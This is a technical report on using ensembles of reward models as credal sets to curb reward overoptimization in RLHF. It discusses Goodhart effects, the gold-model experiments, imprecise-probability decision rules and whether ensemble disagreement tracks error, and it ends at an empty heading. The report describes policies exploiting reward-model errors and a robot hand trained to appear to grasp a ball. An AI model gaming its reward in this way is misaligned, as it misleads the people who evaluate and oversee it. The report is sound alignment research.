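# Reward-model ensembles as approximate credal sets for conservative optimization

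## Learned rewards, how they are exploited, and why one might use sets of probabilities

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which ought to be high when people would like the response and low when they would not. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developers collect many thousands of these judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its persistent weakness is that the reward model makes mistakes, and training steers the language model towards responses whose scores are too high.

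An ensemble is a group of reward models, its members, that score the same responses. Where the members disagree, the developer has some reason to think that the human judgements did not settle the matter. In the philosophy of probability, a credal set is a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not single out one. This report is about how far an ensemble of reward models can serve as a credal set over what people value.

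### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between human judgements and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r for the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) present it in *Helping or Herding?*, then reads

P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

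Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Fitting r means maximizing the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the recorded choices. In practice, r is a language model with a different final layer. For example, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced the layer that turns a pretrained network's internal state into words with one that outputs a single number.

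The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding any constant C(x) to every score for a given prompt x leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model but causes problems with several, because two members may rank responses identically and still differ in the overall level of their scores.

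### Optimizing against the score

The language model in training is the policy, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, minus a cost for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π favours responses that π₀ seldom gave. The number λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Most of the work described below uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in many small steps.

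This objective has an exact solution, which *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses. In the present notation, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Much of the trouble comes from the exponential, which turns a small error in the score into a large error in behaviour. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point and λ is 0.1, the response's weight rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The penalty does not distinguish accurate scores from inflated ones.

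The other common method leaves the policy untouched. Best-of-n draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ from it and returns the one with the highest score:

chosen response = argmax over y₁, …, yₙ of r(x, yₖ).

The divergence of this procedure from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Selection takes more computation at every use but requires no training, so it is convenient for studying what happens when one optimizes hard against a reward model.

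### Overoptimization and the gold model

As optimization continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, while true quality improves at first and then falls. This is overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Observing it requires some access to true quality, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in their place. They generated pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. With 100,000 such comparisons, a tenth of them held back for validation, they trained "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored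 its responses with the gold model as well. Because the gold model defines what is good in this setup, they could measure true quality at every stage.

The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves described it:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

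Here α governs the early gain and β the rate at which errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They proposed this curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a fit after the fact. Larger proxies had smaller β. The KL penalty stopped the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the problem persists without an explicit score.

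Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, since independent noise alone would not make the score fall. Suppose the proxy were the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores would then pick partly for quality and partly for noise, and the expected gold score would rise by a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the rise in the proxy, or half if the variances were equal. The policy would improve less than the proxy score indicated, but it would never get worse. Unfamiliar responses can introduce a different kind of error. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimization will lengthen answers until longer is no longer better. Ensembles may help with such errors because members that fit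 the same data must roughly agree on familiar responses but can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

More data also helps, though slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each quantity of data they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. They also derived a ceiling for a simplified world in which the gold scores of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

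s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the data carry no information about any others, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about s√(2 log N). In the experiment with the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, against 57 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the square root is less secure than the slowness. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a five-hundredfold increase, √(log M) grows by about 40 per cent. A developer who hopes to outrun overoptimization by collecting labels faces a steep bill, and has a motive to find out where the existing labels leave the reward model ignorant.

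The gold-model method measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels. It treats the labels as correct by definition, so it cannot measure how far they depart from what people actually want, which is a serious limitation for any claim about human values. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and gave the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

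### Ignorance and disagreement among people

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons, which its output does not distinguish. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses the standard terms epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited, biased or incomplete data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that would remain however much data one had. Suppose a thousand people compare a frank answer and a gentle answer to the same personal question, and five hundred choose each. The estimated probability that someone prefers the frank answer is one half, accurate to within about three percentage points, but the next person's choice is still unpredictable. If nobody has compared answers like these, a reward model may still happen to score the two equally, and the Bradley–Terry formula then also gives one half. More comparisons would be a waste of money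 in the first case, but they are what the developer needs in the second.

Annotators usually agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Such variation need not prevent learning. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6 per cent of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, but the peak gold score still grew with the quantity of data in much the same way. If annotators are biased, however, and consistently prefer answers that merely look correct, more labels from them will not reduce the uncertainty about what they would want on reflection, even though that uncertainty is epistemic.

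A good warning signal for optimization would therefore respond to ignorance but not to disagreement among people. A single fitted reward model provides no such signal, because it returns a definite score for every response, including those about which the data contain no information.

### Sets of probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians have long argued about the same difficulty. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a single probability distribution represents a rational person's uncertainty, however little evidence they have. The philosopher Isaac Levi opposed this view from 1974 onwards. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi, 1985) represents a state of belief by a credal set, which is a set of distributions that are all permissible for calculating expected values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee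 in which each distribution is one member's opinion. Levi also required the set to be convex, meaning that if it contains p and q, it contains every weighted average of them. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, his reason was that these averages are possible ways of resolving the conflict between p and q, which someone who has suspended judgement should not rule out in advance.

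Daniel Ellsberg's urn example illustrates why one might use a set of distributions instead of a single one. The urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. A credal set that fixes the probability of red at one third and lets the probability of black range from zero to two thirds accommodates both. The example is not decisive, however. The encyclopedia also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it, and a single distribution can represent that suspicion.

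The better argument is about evidence. Levi held that a person may see clearly that, on the evidence available, "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, which summarizes the theory of his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, calls the opposite view the "Bayesian dogma of precision". His example is someone who has made three rough judgements about the result of a football match. Maximum entropy, a popular rule for choosing one distribution from the many that fit, assigns a probability of one third each to a win, a draw and a loss. It assigns the same probabilities for someone with no information about the match, so the single distribution does not show which person knows more.

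A gamble f is any quantity whose value depends on how things turn out. Its lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest expected values that distributions in the credal set give it. Walley interprets the lower expectation as the highest price at which one is committed to buying the gamble, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which one is committed to selling it. At prices between the two, the theory requires neither buying nor selling.

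Two bets from *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999) show how using a set of probabilities can change a decision. The first pays $55 if a hypothesis H is true and loses $45 if it is false. The second pays $55 if H is false and loses $45 if it is true. If H has probability q, the expected values in dollars are 100q − 45 for the first bet and 55 − 100q for the second. Suppose the evidence shows only that q lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The first bet then has a lower expectation of −$5 and an upper expectation of $25, and the second has −$15 and $15. A Bayesian who settles on the midpoint, 0.55, values the first bet at $10 and would buy it at any lower price. Someone who goes by the lower expectation would decline it even if it were free.

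Two features of the example carry over to reward models. First, the extremes occur at the ends of the range because an expected value is linear in the probabilities. For a set with finitely many corners, it is therefore enough to check the corners, so a short list of distributions can represent an infinite set. Second, the worst case depends on the bet, since a low q reduces the expected value of the first and a high q reduces that of the second. The two bets together pay $10 for certain, although their separate lower expectations add up to −$20. Using the worst case for each option separately can therefore be much more cautious than using the worst case for all of them together.

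Walley and Levi both insist that a set of probabilities need not represent uncertainty about one true but hidden distribution, though Walley allows that it sometimes does. In a gold-model experiment there is clearly a true reward, which a set of rewards may or may not contain, but it is harder to say whether human values supply one.

### The proposal

Several reward models can stand for a credal set over what people value, and a system can then act cautiously with respect to that set. A developer trains the members on human comparisons, varying the random seed, the data or the underlying network, and treats each as one permissible account of people's preferences. In training, the policy receives the lowest of the members' scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. In use, the system may instead abstain when the members disagree, either refusing or passing the decision to a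 person. Coste and colleagues justify using the lowest score on the grounds that, as long as at least one member does not overrate a response, the policy gains nothing by exploiting the others. But when every member overrates a response, the lowest score is also too high and the members may not disagree at all. Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of such shared error.

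## Reading an ensemble as a credal set

An ensemble of reward models can be read as a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, over its k members r₁, …, rₖ. The members are candidates for the reward function that describes what people value. A distribution over them gives them nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λₖ that add up to one. A Bayesian chooses one distribution, often with equal weights, and uses the weighted average of the members' scores. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't favour any distribution over the others keeps them all as the credal set.

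Giving a response is then a gamble in Walley's sense. Its reward is r₁(x, y) if r₁ is the right reward function, r₂(x, y) if r₂ is, and so on, and its expected value is λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λₖrₖ(x, y). This weighted average is itself a reward function, and the set of all such averages is the convex hull of the members. The hull of two members is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle.

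Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, over prompts and responses, when rᵢ supplies the scores. Under the weights λ the policy's expected reward is

λ₁V₁(π) + … + λₖVₖ(π).

As with Levi's bets, the smallest value lies at a corner of the set, which here means that one member has all the weight. Hence

lower expected reward of π = min over i of Vᵢ(π).

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply the same argument to language models that answer questions. They train several adapters (small add-ons) for one frozen model, varying the training settings and resampling the data, and take the convex hull of the adapters' predictions as a credal set. They treat the adapters as a sensitivity analysis that shows how much an answer depends on fine-tuning choices the data do not settle. This interpretation also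 suits reward models, because it does not require any one member of the ensemble to be correct.

Allowing every weighting is a strong choice, however, because one low-scoring member out of five lowers the worst case as much as four would. Adding a member can reduce the lower expected reward but never increase it, so figures from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable. A developer who finds this excessive can use a smaller credal set. If each of five members must have a weight of at least 0.1, the lower expected reward is half the members' minimum plus half their average.

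### One minimum for the policy or one for each response

In practice, developers usually take the minimum before averaging over responses. They give each response the lowest score from any ensemble member, then train the policy on these scores. This is more conservative than using the lower expected reward.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that r₁ scores them (2, 0), and that r₂ scores them (0, 2). A policy that gives each response half the time has an expected reward of 1 according to r₁ and also according to r₂, so its lower expected reward is 1. But the lowest score of each response is 0, and the average of these minima is 0. In general,

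E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)] ≤ minᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)],

where the expectations are over the policy's responses. On the left a different member can supply the score for each response, whereas on the right one member must supply them all.

The stricter rule is also a lower expected reward, but over a larger set of reward functions. Each reward function can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are the scores of the two responses. The hull is the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), where the two scores add up to 2. The reward function that uses the lowest score of each response is (0, 0), which is not on the segment. The larger set includes it by letting each score vary independently between its lowest and highest values, which gives the square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Both members score one of the two responses as good, and the square loses this information.

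Researchers in robust decision-making call a set of this kind rectangular. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study sequential decisions in which the reward function is unknown but lies in a given set. The standard method takes the worst case in each state separately. They prove that this solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing the original set. When there are many states, that rectangular set can be far larger than the original.

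For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the state and the response to the action. An intermediate rule can therefore require a single member to score all the responses to a given prompt, but allow a different member for the next prompt. With only one prompt, as above, this rule still gives the even mix a value of 1.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, prove for classifiers that if the evidence constrains each input's labels separately, the worst expected loss equals the average of the worst losses for the individual inputs. Separate minima are therefore right for someone who thinks that a reward model's errors on different prompts are unrelated. But that is hard to believe of many errors, such as a bias towards long answers, which is likely to affect thousands of prompts in the same direction.

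The choice between the rules also affects which policy ranks highest. Suppose there is a third response that both members score at 0.5. If policies are ranked by the lowest score for each response, the third response is best, with 0.5 against 0 for each of the other two. If they are ranked by the lower expected reward, an even mix of the other two is better, with 1. Whether the mix is actually better depends on whether a good answer to one user makes up for a bad answer to another. It does if the developer cares about the average over many conversations. If one bad answer can do damage that good answers elsewhere do not repair, the mix is much less valuable, and the stricter rule of using the lowest score for each response is easier to defend.

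Current methods take the worst case either for each response separately or for the policy as a whole. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward in the ensemble for each prompt-response pair and optimizes the policy against it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule as the limit of a model in which an adversary distorts the reward of each response separately. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) instead uses one adversarial reward function for the whole policy. This function minimizes the sum of the policy's expected advantage over a baseline policy and a measure of how badly the function fits the human comparisons. The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores cancels out because the first term depends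 only on the difference in reward between the two policies.

Some experimental evidence, though imperfect, suggests that taking a minimum for the whole policy works better. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a continuous set of reward functions instead of an ensemble. The set comes from varying the final-layer weights of one reward model within a region around their fitted values. This region is widest in the directions where the comparisons provide the least information. The paper proves that minimizing over the region for the whole policy is less conservative than penalizing each response for its own uncertainty.

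They then trained policies on two datasets of human preferences, one of dialogues and one of summaries, and had GPT-4 and human annotators compare the results. Their method beat a penalty applied to each response, using the same uncertainty estimates, by 36.0 per cent to 24.5 on dialogues and by 67.0 to 30.0 on summaries, with the rest ties. But the method also measures rewards relative to a set of reference responses. On summaries, the full method beat a version without the references by 74.0 per cent to 17.0, a wider margin than it had over the penalty. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the references.

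### Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality

Choosing the option with the highest lower expected reward is called maximin, or Γ-maximin in the statistical literature. It is one way to decide with a credal set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares it with several others, two of which are important here.

E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps every option that has the highest expected reward under at least one distribution in the set. Walley's maximality rule removes an option only if one other option has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set. Maximin normally returns one option, but the other two may return several and do not rank them.

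Maximality is easy to check with an ensemble. One response beats another under every weighting exactly when every member gives it the higher score. E-admissibility takes a little more work, because a response can be the best under a mixture of members without being the best for any single member. For example, suppose we add a third response, which both members score at 1.5, to the earlier two with scores (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each member ranks it second, but with equal weights its expected reward is 1.5, while the others have only 1. Checking E-admissibility therefore requires solving a small linear programme for each response.

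If both members instead score the added response at 0.5, the rules give different results. Maximin selects it if the system cannot randomize between responses. Maximality retains it because neither of the other responses scores higher according to both members. E-admissibility rejects it because, under any weighting of the members, at least one of the other responses has an expected reward of 1 or more.

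Troffaes gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin falls. E-admissibility keeps three other bets, and maximality keeps those three plus the certain one. One of the E-admissible bets pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so someone who can randomize has no reason to accept 2.35.

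Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option and every maximin option is maximal. E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options or when the chooser can randomize among all the options, as a language model can by sampling its responses. For maximin, Gadot and colleagues show that with a convex set of reward functions, the best worst-case value over policies equals the value obtained by first choosing the least favourable reward function and then optimizing the policy for it. In the example with scores (2, 0) and (0, 2), the least favourable function is the midpoint (1, 1), and the even mix is one of the best policies for it. The conflict between maximin and E-admissibility thus arises when a system has to commit to a single response, as best-of-n does.

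The rules also differ in how their output reflects ignorance. As evidence accumulates and the credal set shrinks, E-admissibility and maximality return the same options or fewer. Maximin usually returns one option even in complete ignorance, so its output does not show how much the evidence supports the choice. However, it gives every response or policy a number, which a training algorithm needs.

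### Three answers and five members

Consider three candidate answers to a prompt, with scores from an ensemble of five members:

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The true value of C is −1. All five members overrate it by nearly three points, and they agree closely while doing so.

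Suppose first that only A and B are available. The average score favours B, and maximin selects A. E-admissibility and maximality keep both, because four members score B higher and r₅ scores A higher. If the other four members share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher expected reward once r₅ has more than a third of the weight, compared with the fifth it has under equal weighting. The value of maximin's caution depends on whether r₅ has detected a real defect in B or is simply a poor reward model, and we cannot tell which from the scores.

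If the policy may randomize between A and B, its lower expected reward is highest, at 0.935, when it gives B about 3 per cent of the time. A alone gets 0.9. Adding a little of B helps because r₃ gives A a slightly low score and B a higher one. If the minimum is taken separately for each response, any use of B reduces the value.

When C is added, maximin selects it instead of A, because C's lowest score is 1.7. E-admissibility and maximality both return B and C. They drop A because every member scores C at least 0.7 higher, and they keep B and C because r₁ still scores B highest and r₅ scores C highest. All three rules therefore retain C, whose true value is −1, and maximin, the most cautious of them, selects only C. No weighting of the members gives C an expected reward below 1.7, so none of these rules can correct the mistake. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that the menu contains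 an answer like C.

Maximin also has the weakness that its choice can depend on the overall level of a member's scores for a prompt, which is arbitrary. For example, r₅ could equally have given 5 to A and 3 to B instead of 1 and −1. The lowest score of B would then be 2, and maximin would choose B over A. E-admissibility and maximality would give the same results as before, since they depend only on differences between options within each member. A developer who wants to use the minimum must therefore first put the members' scores on a common scale.

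### Credal sets from classifier ensembles

Most work on turning ensembles into credal sets concerns classifiers, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of labels. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) builds a credal set from an already trained ensemble. It records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label, and the credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within these limits.

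Their illustration uses three weather forecasts. The first gives probabilities of 0.2 for rain, 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud. The second gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the third gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The limits are therefore 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. The set of distributions within these limits corresponds to the square in the two-response example, and it too is larger than the hull. For instance, it contains the distribution with 0.2 for rain, 0.1 for sun and 0.7 for cloud, which is not a weighted average of the forecasts. An average could reach 0.7 for cloud only by putting all its weight on the second forecast, which gives rain 0.1.

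To get a single prediction, the credal wrapper moves each label's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper limit, using the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here the fraction is 0.375, and the prediction is 0.325 for rain, 0.2875 for sun and 0.3875 for cloud.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the larger set with the hull. They train image classifiers on one dataset and test whether the credal set is wider for images from other datasets. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in per cent, that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. With five members, the larger set scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than the hull on all five tests. They attribute this to the larger set's extra width, which is small for familiar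 images and greater for unfamiliar ones. A set that is too loose for choosing actions can therefore be slightly better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because detection only requires ranking them by uncertainty.

The main concern is the source of disagreement among ensemble members. If members differ only in their random seed, their disagreement shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not necessarily how predictions would change if the data in use differed from the training data. An earlier method, credal deep ensembles, gives each network two outputs per label, a lower and an upper probability, and trains the lower one on a worst-case loss that concentrates on difficult examples. Training assumes the same degree of change in the data for every network.

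Wang and colleagues use ordinary networks but train each on a different fraction of every batch, made up of its most difficult examples. With five members and the default settings, the fractions are 1/2, 5/8, 3/4, 7/8 and 1. In a test with twenty members and unfamiliar images from the CIFAR-100 dataset, a standard ensemble scored 90.6. The new training raised the score to 91.6, and adding the credal set raised it to 92.5.

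Training for robustness is attractive for reward models because optimization inevitably produces responses unlike those in the training data. But in many of the hardest comparisons in a preference dataset, the annotator chose carelessly or had unusual tastes, and ensemble members that concentrate on these comparisons may learn the noise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, their method kept its advantage over a standard ensemble with up to 20 per cent of the labels replaced at random, but annotators of preference data disagree more often than that.

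One can also build a credal set without an ensemble. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) takes a single trained classifier and shifts its output for one label up and down until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its maximum. The label's probabilities at the two ends of this range become its lower and upper bounds. The result approximates the set of all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. An ensemble of reward models is at most a small sample from the corresponding set, and probably an unrepresentative one, since training pushes every member towards the best fit.

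For their language models, Manchingal and colleagues use a simpler decision rule, interval dominance. The model commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it exceeds the highest any adapter gives to any alternative. On multiple-choice questions the models committed in 73 to 91 per cent of cases, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were correct. The rule needs only the lowest and highest value for each answer, but it can keep answers that maximality would rule out. If every member in the earlier example scored an answer D 0.1 below C, D's highest score would be 1.8 and C's lowest would be 1.7, so interval dominance would keep D even though all five members agree that C is better.

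### Reward functions and preference probabilities

The credal sets in this work on classifiers contain distributions over labels. In preference data, the label is the response a person chooses, so the equivalent set contains probabilities of preferring one response to another. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two reward scores into such a probability, so an ensemble of reward models gives a set of them. In the example, r₁ scores B one point above A, which gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers B, while r₅ scores B two points below A, which gives 0.12. Across the five members, this probability ranges from 0.12 to 0.75, while the probability that a person prefers C to A ranges only from 0.67 to 0.71.

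A set of preference probabilities describes how likely the next person is to choose each response, so it can easily represent disagreement among people. If enough people vote and they split evenly between two responses, the set is a narrow one around one half. A set of reward functions describes how valuable the responses are. Each function can represent the even split only by giving both responses equal scores, which is also how it represents two responses that everybody finds equally good.

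The distinction can affect which policy looks better. Suppose one ensemble member scores a policy 10 points above a baseline on one prompt in ten and 1 point below it on the others. The policy's average reward is 0.1 higher than the baseline's, but people would prefer its answers only 34 per cent of the time. The average reward depends on the size of the 10-point lead, which the data may not be able to establish. A 10-point lead corresponds to a preference probability of 0.99995 and a 7-point lead to 0.9991, and few datasets contain enough comparisons of similar responses to tell the two apart.

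Averaging rewards also differs from averaging probabilities. If one member scores two responses equally and another scores the first four points higher, the average lead is two points, which gives a 0.88 probability that the first is preferred. The members' own probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average to 0.74. The convex hull of the rewards and the convex hull of the probabilities still cover the same range of probabilities for a single pair of responses, because the Bradley–Terry probability increases with the reward difference, but they generally differ when there are several pairs.

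A set of preference probabilities can also come directly from the annotators. Wang and Chau take the share of votes for the most popular label as a lower limit on its probability and leave the rest unassigned. If six out of ten annotators prefer y₂, their set contains every probability from 0.6 to 1. This is questionable when there are only two labels, because a six-to-four vote hardly rules out an even split. But they also point out that fitting several models to fixed labels cannot restore alternatives discarded during labelling. If a developer records the six-to-four vote only as "y₂ preferred", every ensemble member trains on what looks like a unanimous judgement.

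## Choosing the members and putting their scores on one scale

An ensemble can represent uncertainty only about questions on which its members differ. If five reward models have learned the same thing, their convex hull is close to a single point, and the lower expected reward is almost the same as the average. Developers who train several reward models on one set of comparisons therefore need a way to make them differ, and the more effective ways tend to require more compute. Another problem is that the members' raw scores have no common zero.

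### Seeds, samples and shared networks

The simplest method is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial values of the new final layer and the order of the training comparisons, as *DMoERM* (2024) describes. Everything else stays the same. Each member needs its own fine-tuning run and its own copy of the network in memory.

A developer can also vary the data. For each member, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from a different subset of about half the comparisons. This is a version of bootstrap sampling, in which statisticians resample their data to see how much a result depends on the particular sample. It needs no extra computation, but it leaves each member with less data.

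Memory is often the main obstacle, since all the members have to score responses while the policy trains. If the network has M parameters excluding its final layer, and the final layer has L, then k separate reward models need k(M + L) parameters. Members that share the network and have only their own final layers, or heads, need M + kL. A compromise is to also give each member its own adapter, a set of A parameters that modifies the shared network's computations. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the total for this design as M + kL + kA.

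*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten heads on one shared copy of the Gemma 2B network, which needed 9.34 gigabytes of storage instead of the roughly 90 that ten separate reward models would have needed. Each head had 2,048 trainable parameters, so each member's score was a different weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers from the shared network. If the network produces the same numbers for a good response and a bad one, each member gives both the same score.

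Adapters allow more variation. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found them more effective than heads against reward hacking (overoptimization). But *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that adapters initialized with different random values estimated uncertainty poorly, probably because they ended up too similar. It therefore adds a term to the training objective that increases the nuclear norm of a matrix made by stacking the members' adapters. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it tends to be larger when the adapters are less alike. The added term makes the parameters differ, but it does not ensure that the members disagree where data are scarce.

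A survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, finds the same difficulty throughout deep learning, where members that share more parameters can differ less in their behaviour. In BatchEnsemble, a popular parameter-saving method, members differ only by a simple rescaling of the shared weights, and they behaved almost identically.

Some evidence favours sharing a network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained policies against a single reward model, three separate ones, and three heads on a shared network of 1.3 billion parameters. A larger gold model scored the policies trained against the heads about as high as those trained against the separate models, and both higher than those trained against the single model. However, the separate models were also built on the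 same pretrained network, so the experiment shows only that heads can match models fine-tuned from different seeds, not whether either kind of ensemble varies enough.

### Does the spread track the error?

Gleave and Irving tested this directly, with reward models for summaries built on language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They first used the spread to decide which pairs of summaries to label. If a large spread indicates ignorance, labels for high-spread pairs should improve a reward model more than labels for random pairs. When they selected 4,096 pairs from a pool of about 93,000, choosing by spread was no better than choosing at random.

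To have a known truth for their second experiment, they trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its preference probabilities as correct. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of labels sampled from those probabilities, and compared the variance of the members' predictions with the actual error for each pair of summaries. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the pairs had the same order by variance as by error, was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's spread accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Bootstrap sampling raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The arbitrary constants in the members' scores cannot explain the weak result, because the spread was measured in preference probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores.

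The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When they gave one summary a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 per cent of the time. An ensemble can thus be well calibrated overall even if the spread of its members' predictions is a poor guide to which of its average predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared base model was the cause. All the members start from the same model, and fine-tuning on a modest number of comparisons changes each one only slightly. Networks trained from scratch with different seeds usually reach quite different solutions, which Gillis and Trappenberg give as the main reason ordinary ensembles work well. Gleave and Irving's explanation was only a conjecture in 2022, and the summarization task was narrow.

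### Varying the pretraining seed

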